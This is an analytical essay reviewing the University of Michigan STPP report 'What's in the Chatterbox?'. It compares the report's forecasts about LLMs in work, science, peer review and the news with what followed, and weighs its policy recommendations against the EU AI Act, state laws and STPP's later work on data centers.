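"What's in the Chatterbox?" predicted that workers would resist LLMs, first through unions and then more widely. It drew on the fight over self-checkout, in which some cashiers went on strike and the United Food and Commercial Workers union campaigned against Amazon's cashierless stores. Some shoppers refused to use the machines, out of solidarity or because machines don't pay income tax. The report also predicted quieter resistance, like that of a truck driver who reprogrammed his electronic monitor to play solitaire.

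The authors predicted that unions would act first and that skilled professions would be affected. The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike fits both forecasts. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days, and pay, staffing and AI were all central to the dispute. Under the contract that followed, a studio can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and it must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. But the writers were well organized and hard to replace, so they had far more leverage than a call center worker whose employer can move the work abroad.

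### Authorship and suspicion

The writers were fighting partly over credit, and Okerlund and colleagues expected the question of credit to spread to every field that depends on writing. Their historical example was the typewriter, which made forgery easier because courts could no longer use handwriting to tell who wrote a document. Document examiners then learned to link a page to a particular typewriter by its spacing, alignment and ribbon. Okerlund and colleagues imagined examiners doing similar work on LLM text. But millions of people use the same LLM, so an examiner who identified the model still wouldn't know who had used it or how much of the text that person had written.

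Turnitin, the plagiarism-detection software, is a better comparison. It checks a student's essay against a database of earlier essays and published sources. Students responded by buying custom essays and sharing advice on avoiding detection. "What's in the Chatterbox?" predicted that LLMs would start the same arms race, that companies would sell tools to both sides, and that the long-term result would be "cultures of suspicion on a massive scale."

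LLMs make the problem harder because they usually write new sentences, which match nothing in a database. A detector has to judge by style, so it will sometimes flag an honest student's work. Suppose, for illustration, that an LLM wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the other 900. It will flag 90 essays by the LLM and 18 by students, so students will have written one in six of the flagged essays. Even a fairly accurate detector can therefore make students distrust their school.

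Detection has held up better than this might suggest. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five people who often wrote with LLMs was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI text or made it sound more human. Most automatic detectors did worse. But few schools could have five such people read every essay, and an innocent student would find it hard to disprove an expert's opinion that a text sounds like AI.

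"What's in the Chatterbox?" also expected LLMs to leave people with fewer shared facts. For decades, most Americans who watched the evening news chose one of three networks. CNN arrived in 1980, followed by Fox News and MSNBC in 1996, and the cable channels came to serve different audiences and often covered different events. The report expected LLMs to divide people further by tailoring the news to each user. But it also said LLMs could help outsiders challenge experts. Residents of Norco, Louisiana, had built air monitors out of buckets to record bursts of pollution that official samples missed, and an LLM could help such a group with the science.

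This forecast is hard to reconcile with the report's warning that LLMs favor dominant language patterns and flatten nuance. If millions of people ask a few models the same question and get much the same answer, they may end up with more facts in common, as they did when there were three television networks. The outcome depends on how far developers let a user's politics shape factual answers. Cable news is a poor guide to what developers will do, because a cable channel can profit from a single political audience, while a company with a general-purpose chatbot wants customers of every view.

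### Publishers, citations and English

The science chapter begins with commercial publishers such as Elsevier, which control most recent papers. These papers were therefore missing from the main corpora in 2022. "What's in the Chatterbox?" expected publishers to build their own LLMs from them and bundle the models with journal subscriptions. It expected scientists to try to build free alternatives, but to face the same difficulty as the rivals of Myriad Genetics. Myriad lost its US monopoly on testing for mutations linked to breast and ovarian cancer in 2013, but kept its database of test results private. Scientists who wanted a public database had to rely on patients and doctors to send in their results.

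Publishers did build AI products. In January 2024 Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which answers questions using abstracts from its database of research papers. But Elsevier used a model from OpenAI, so in the report's terms it became an app developer rather than an LLM developer.

The authors wrongly thought publishers were unlikely to sell their text to large technology companies, because doing so would in effect make it available to everyone. In May 2024 Informa, the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal in which Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its content. An LLM trained on a paper doesn't normally give its users a copy, so a publisher can accept such a deal and still sell subscriptions. The mistake is more surprising because the authors mention elsewhere in the chapter that journals might charge LLM developers for their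 articles.

The authors expected scientists to treat an LLM's answers as general knowledge and cite fewer papers. They thought LLMs were less likely to learn to name their sources, but predicted that any that did would favor already famous papers. Scopus AI and many other tools now list sources. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) analyzed papers from three large preprint repositories and found that LLM use led scientists to discover a broader range of earlier research, contrary to the forecast.

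The same study found that LLMs increased the number of manuscripts scientists produced and lowered barriers for those whose first language isn't English. Okerlund and colleagues had predicted that LLMs would help scientists with their writing. They also thought this help would strengthen the position of English, which is plausible because a Brazilian researcher who can easily publish in English has less reason to publish in Portuguese.

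More papers could also mean more false findings. The authors feared that scientists would use LLMs to search huge datasets for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a researcher who tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables will find about 50 that seem related. LLMs may also suggest ideas faster than scientists can test them, which would make this fear more credible, though an untested idea only becomes a false finding if someone publishes it as a result.

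### Peer review

Journals rely on unpaid experts to review new papers, and editors struggle to find enough reviewers. "What's in the Chatterbox?" predicted that editors would turn to LLMs for help and that the LLMs' reviews would be conservative. If an editor used an LLM to check for approved methods, scientists would write to pass that check, much as schoolteachers teach to standardized tests. Papers on unfamiliar subjects, or on structural racism, might suffer most.

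"What's in the Chatterbox?" also predicted that scientists would rebel if publishers replaced their judgment with software. It compared this to what happened at the US Patent Office after an 1836 law required it to hire technically trained examiners. The examiners found that few applications deserved a patent, and patent agents and lawyers protested until the office lowered its standards.

Nearly the reverse happened, because reviewers began using LLMs on their own initiative. Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection software, analyzed the reviews submitted to a leading AI conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, and estimated that about 21% were written entirely by AI. AI researchers probably use LLMs more than other scientists do, so the figure may be much lower in other fields. Still, the patent comparison did not account for the appeal of LLMs to unpaid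 reviewers with deadlines.

### Do LLMs only repeat the past?

The forecast of conservative reviews depends on a broader claim about LLMs, that "they replicate the past." In a narrow sense this is true. A model whose corpus ends in 2021 won't know a word coined in 2022 unless someone supplies it. The authors also doubted that a model trained on old papers could cope with new science. But new work often combines old ideas, and a mathematical proof can consist entirely of familiar steps in a new order. Since GPT-3, developers have also begun to train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, so a model can learn methods that its corpus doesn't contain.

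Results in mathematics are strong evidence against the claim. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which LLMs propose changes to computer programs and software tests the results. The system found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 requires. It did so by trying many candidates. But in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, by writing full proofs for five of the six new problems. AI systems have since solved major open problems. The Michigan team had expected the biggest changes in fields that analyze text, such as the digital humanities.

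However, LLMs' success at producing new results in mathematics doesn't show that they can review papers well. Software can often check whether a proof is valid, but there is no definitive standard for checking whether a paper is original and important.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested how well LLMs generate and judge research ideas, with the help of more than 100 researchers who work on language processing. In blind reviews, the researchers rated an LLM's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. LLMs were worse at judging ideas. The best one agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the human standard was also low, as the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024, so the result may no longer hold for LLMs. *What's in the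 Chatterbox?* acknowledges that human reviewers also struggle to recognize novelty, but it doesn't address whether an LLM would have to be good at this or only as good as the people it replaced.

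## What did it recommend, and who used it after ChatGPT?

Okerlund and colleagues made twelve policy recommendations, mostly to the US government. The most ambitious was to have a federal agency approve LLMs. By late 2026 no US agency had that power, but the European Union had adopted weaker forms of several proposals, and some US states had adopted a few. After ChatGPT's release, STPP kept making many of the report's arguments, mainly in advice to local governments and research on data centers.

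### Federal approval and monitoring

"What's in the Chatterbox?" suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, as the regulator. The commission would first define an LLM, then judge each model on its accuracy, the diversity and upkeep of its corpus, the security of its data and the developer's openness. Developers would have to give regulators their corpora for periodic testing, in a form that someone with a basic knowledge of computing could understand. Users could file public complaints, and developers would have to explain in writing how they had dealt with each one. All LLM output would carry a label with information about the developer.

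The EU's AI Act comes closest to this, with the monitoring that the report recommended but not the approval. Companies can release general-purpose models without permission, but they must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

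In the United States, states have done more than Congress. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the law deals with disasters, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. The state also publishes only anonymous summaries, so someone whose chatbot mistranslated a medical form would still have no public place to complain.

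Labeling rules also differ from the proposal. The AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated output, including text, in a way that software can detect. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, the report's only subject. Text is the hardest of these to label, because a user can copy a paragraph into an email without the label.

### Objections to approval

Approval would burden small developers most. If it cost $1 million per model, it would have added more than a fifth to GPT-3's estimated training cost, but it would be negligible for Anthropic today. A volunteer group such as EleutherAI might never apply. Approval could therefore strengthen the few companies whose dominance worried the authors. A legislature could reduce this problem by exempting small models or paying for their tests.

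An exemption for small models needs a definition of "small," and any definition will become outdated. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. But the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls quickly, so a model below the threshold may soon match one that was above it. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which helps, but it would have to make many individual decisions. Regulators would also have to decide whether each fine-tuned version of an open-weight model needs its own approval.

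A US court might see the diversity test as a restriction on speech, because a federal agency that rejected a model for its insufficiently diverse corpus would be judging which writing deserved more space. The agency would face less legal risk if it tested results instead, such as whether a model understands African American English as well as other dialects.

The best argument for approval is that a company can withdraw a chatbot but can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even so, the report's criteria would miss much of what now worries lawmakers, such as whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Governments have begun to oversee models largely because of those dangers, and have paid less attention to bias, which the report recommended that regulators test for.

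### Should developers open their corpora?

The report's recommendations to government would give only regulators access to corpora, but its code of conduct asks developers to give access to other developers and "interested stakeholders" as well. Companies can object that their choice of text is a trade secret. That is a weak argument against showing it to regulators, who already handle drug companies' confidential data, but a stronger one against publishing it.

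Publishing a corpus can also spread the harm it is meant to expose. Anyone can read the private details in it, and a company that publishes copyrighted books is distributing them. EleutherAI's corpus, the Pile, included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Because the corpus was open, authors could find out that their books were in it. But in 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got a website to take Books3 down, and other developers could reasonably conclude that keeping their corpora secret was safer.

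Even with access, regulators would need software to search and sample GPT-3's corpus, because a person who read the equivalent of a book a day would take more than 1,500 years to get through it. A search tool could also let authors check for their own work without giving everyone a copy of the corpus. The summaries that the EU requires are far less useful for this, since they describe the main sources without listing every text.

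### Apps, privacy and copyright

"What's in the Chatterbox?" recommended closer scrutiny for apps with higher stakes, so a tool for criminal justice or patient care would face a thorough evaluation. Regulators would ask whether the developer had chosen a suitable LLM, how likely false or dangerous answers were, and what the social and psychological effects might be. The AI Act follows the same principle, with stricter duties for uses such as hiring and public benefits, though these take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed this approach in April 2021, a year before the report, so the report can't have been its source.

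"What's in the Chatterbox?" also called for a comprehensive federal privacy law. Congress has not passed one, though about 20 states have their own. The report also recommended that government apps, including software that assesses defendants before trial, never "harvest" information that identifies a person. Read literally, this would ban such software, because it can't assess defendants without identifying them. A ban on keeping the data or using it for something else would be more practical.

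The report also recommended clear rules on the copyright status of "LLM-generated inventions and artistic works." This confuses copyright with patent law, which protects inventions. The United States now has fairly clear rules for both. A patent requires a human inventor. For copyright, the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't make a user the author of what an AI system produces, although a person's own creative changes can qualify for protection.

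Two other proposals have only loose equivalents. The report proposed that a standards body publish yearly evaluations of LLMs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued voluntary guidance and tested some models, including DeepSeek's, but it doesn't publish a yearly comparison. The report also proposed that agencies employ a "Chief Human Rights in Tech" officer to advise on purchases and monitor the effects. Federal agencies now have chief AI officers, but under guidance from 2025 a large part of their job is to promote AI.

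### Data centers, workers and research funding

"What's in the Chatterbox?" recommended that every environmental assessment of a new data center consider local utility prices, marginalized communities, climate change and human rights in mining. The first three are reasonable subjects for a local permit. Mining is harder to include, because a planning board can't easily find out where the cobalt in a server came from.

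Federal policy moved the other way in July 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers. That month Nguyen and Green (2025), in *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?*, a study for STPP, noted that no state or federal law directly restricted building data centers and that more than a dozen states offered tax breaks to attract them. Edwards and Vrabel (2026), in *Future of data centers in question*, reported that Democrats were pushing for tougher rules two days after regaining control of Congress in November 2026, as were state lawmakers. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, in *Data Centers in Michigan* (2026), favored judging each proposal separately and scrutinizing the largest carefully.

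"What's in the Chatterbox?" proposed global labor standards for technology workers, including miners. It also called for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, to cover psychological risks, which would need new regulations. Its other proposals were job retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal health care. The United States has neither a guaranteed basic income nor universal health care. Both would be major reforms even without LLMs, and the report did not estimate their cost.

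The last recommendation, for more National Science Foundation funding, has partly succeeded. The report recommended that the agency fund models that serve marginalized communities, maintenance of existing models and research on social effects. It also suggested an LLM for science, built from public journal articles. In August 2025 the foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, to build open models for scientists. Ai2 publishes its training data as well as its models, so the project fits the report's call for openness. But it does not put low-income communities in charge of development, which was the report's first priority.

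### Advice to developers and journals

The code of conduct repeats some of these demands as voluntary duties. LLM developers should maintain existing models instead of only building new ones, have ethics experts review their corpora, and let authors opt out of having their work included. An opt-out works best before training, since removing a text from the corpus afterward doesn't remove its influence from the finished model. App developers should study a product's social effects before building it and label generated text. Both groups should fund community organizations that want to build their own apps or LLMs.

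The code also warned developers not to treat LLMs as a source of intelligence, because they learn to model language and any knowledge of the world they contain is "coincidental." This was misleading even in 2022. A model predicts the end of "The capital of France is" better if it has learned the answer, so training on text rewards factual knowledge. Such training doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the code would have been more convincing if it had made only that point.

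For science, "What's in the Chatterbox?" recommended that journals that use LLMs to evaluate manuscripts tell prospective authors and not rely on the models completely. It also recommended that journals set rules for judging research that used LLMs, and that papers using them for text analysis describe the corpora and algorithms. Scientists who use a commercial model often can't describe the corpus, because the developer may keep it secret. Requiring them to name the exact model version and publish their prompts would be more realistic.

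### What ChatGPT changed

With ChatGPT, OpenAI was both the LLM developer and the app developer, and it dealt with the public directly. The code of conduct allowed one company to fill both roles, but it called for developers to design and test LLMs for specific purposes and advised against general-purpose products like ChatGPT.

This makes it harder to regulate apps according to their use. A regulator can easily classify welfare-screening software as high-stakes, but someone may ask ChatGPT for a recipe and then about chest pain. If regulators judge the chatbot by its most serious use, it and every similar product fall under the strictest rules. If they judge it by its typical use, its medical advice gets too little scrutiny. EU lawmakers faced a similar problem, because the Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by intended purpose. The final AI Act, passed in 2024, sets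 separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

ChatGPT users know which company to complain to, because OpenAI develops both the model and the app. When one company develops the LLM and another develops the app, each can blame the other. The report's distinction between these two roles is still useful for products such as Elsevier's Scopus AI, which runs on another company's model.

### Who used the report

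Before ChatGPT, the university promoted the report in several forms. STPP's *LLM Implications* put the six forecasts on one page, and Okerlund and colleagues issued a shorter version for scientists. The university's press release listed most of the recommendations but left out those on basic income and health care. It also said that the report called for copyright protection for works by LLMs, but the report called only for clear rules.

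*Nature* interviewed Parthasarathy about the report's implications for science. MultiLingual's *How should large language models be regulated?* used the report to explain the dangers of hateful training text and heavy water use, and highlighted the proposals for federal evaluation and yearly reports. Although MultiLingual covers the language industry, its article didn't mention the forecast that LLMs would translate poorly.

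In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Ford School's *ChatGPT* (2023) offered Parthasarathy to journalists as an expert on the new product and quoted her on what "our research" had shown about models like it. Her statement repeated five of the report's six forecasts almost word for word, leaving out the prediction that institutions would quickly accept LLMs. It didn't name the report. Parthasarathy also returned to the report's method in her 2024 paper on historical cases.

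The report's influence outside the university is harder to establish. Many researchers were calling for audits, labels and open training data in 2022, so the report may not have influenced a law that includes them. STPP's own later publications often discuss the same concerns without mentioning the report, which also makes its influence hard to trace.

### Kleinman's later advice

Molly Kleinman has since concentrated on local government. Her slide presentation for Michigan officials, *AI For Local Governments & Municipalities* (Kleinman, 2024), listed familiar concerns such as civil rights, privacy and labor, and described current AI as neither intelligent nor original. AI's new results in mathematics now make its originality harder to deny than its intelligence.

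The slides were more positive about practical uses. Buenos Aires had a chatbot that answered more than 5 million questions a month on subjects such as vaccinations and bike sharing, and San Jose used software to transcribe and translate its council meetings. The 2022 report, by contrast, expected poor translations and warned institutions against relying on them. The two positions are compatible if the stakes differ, since a mistake about a council vote usually does less harm than one about a dose of medicine.

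In July 2025 Kleinman presented an STPP handbook that helps local governments decide whether to use AI based on the risk. The Ford School's *Kleinman gives keynote on AI regulation at Michigan civil rights forum* (2025) reported his view that when AI goes wrong, the fault is sometimes "the choice to use a technology at all rather than humans." The handbook applies the principle the 2022 report proposed for apps, but gives the decision to the buyer rather than a federal regulator. Kleinman argued that states and towns had to act because there were no comprehensive federal rules. A town can refuse to buy a product or can write conditions into the contract, but it has little power to make OpenAI open its corpus.

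In a 2025 comment on data centers published by the Ford School, Kleinman also questioned whether general-purpose chatbots are worth their cost, asking whether tools like ChatGPT were "serving a purpose in society." This concern resembles the code of conduct's preference for LLMs with specific purposes.

STPP now avoids generative AI in its own publications. *Why We Do Not Use Generative AI* (2025) cites errors, loss of trust, environmental costs, copyright and harm to students' learning. The program has reversed its position on copyright. The 2022 report said developers crawled the web carefully enough to stay within the law, while the new statement says they used copyrighted work without asking or paying. The new claim is too sweeping, because some publishers have sold licenses, as Taylor & Francis's owner did to Microsoft. The statement's evidence on accuracy is also uneven. One link leads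 to a forum thread about a model that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry," which is weak evidence about models in late 2026.

### STPP's work on data centers

Nguyen and Green worked with the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition to extend the 2022 report's environmental argument. Like the report, they warned about electricity bills and water, but their main text didn't repeat the forecast that data centers would displace residents. They added evidence that data centers keep fossil fuel plants open. For example, a coal plant in Omaha, Nebraska, was due to close in 2023 but will run until at least 2026 because of new demand.

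Some figures in "What's in the Chatterbox?" are unreliable. The report says that Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, uses 980 million gallons of water a year, as much as over 4 million homes. That would be about 245 gallons per home per year, less than a typical American household uses in a day. The correct number is closer to 9,000 homes. The report also says that residential electricity rates in Michigan have risen 25% since the company Switch built a data center there, but it doesn't separate the data center's effect from other causes.

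Their recommendations go further than the 2022 report's call for better assessments. They say states should require energy audits, public reporting and new renewable power, and should repeal tax breaks if these measures fail. They expect repeal to slow construction, but also argue that tax breaks don't affect where companies build, quoting a Microsoft executive in support. If the executive is right, a state that repeals its tax break would collect more revenue, which would help schools, but might get just as many data centers. Michigan's tax break runs until 2050 or 2065 and requires only 30 well-paid jobs for an investment of at least $250 million.

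According to the Ford School's *Green discusses local impacts of data centers* (2025), Pennsylvania's environment department asked Green to present these findings to its citizens' advisory council that November. The Ford School's *Growth of data centers requires new policies to mitigate local community impacts* (2025) quoted the coalition's Chris Gilmer-Hill, who named Ypsilanti among the communities at risk. The article then disclosed that the University of Michigan was planning a large computing center in Ypsilanti Township.
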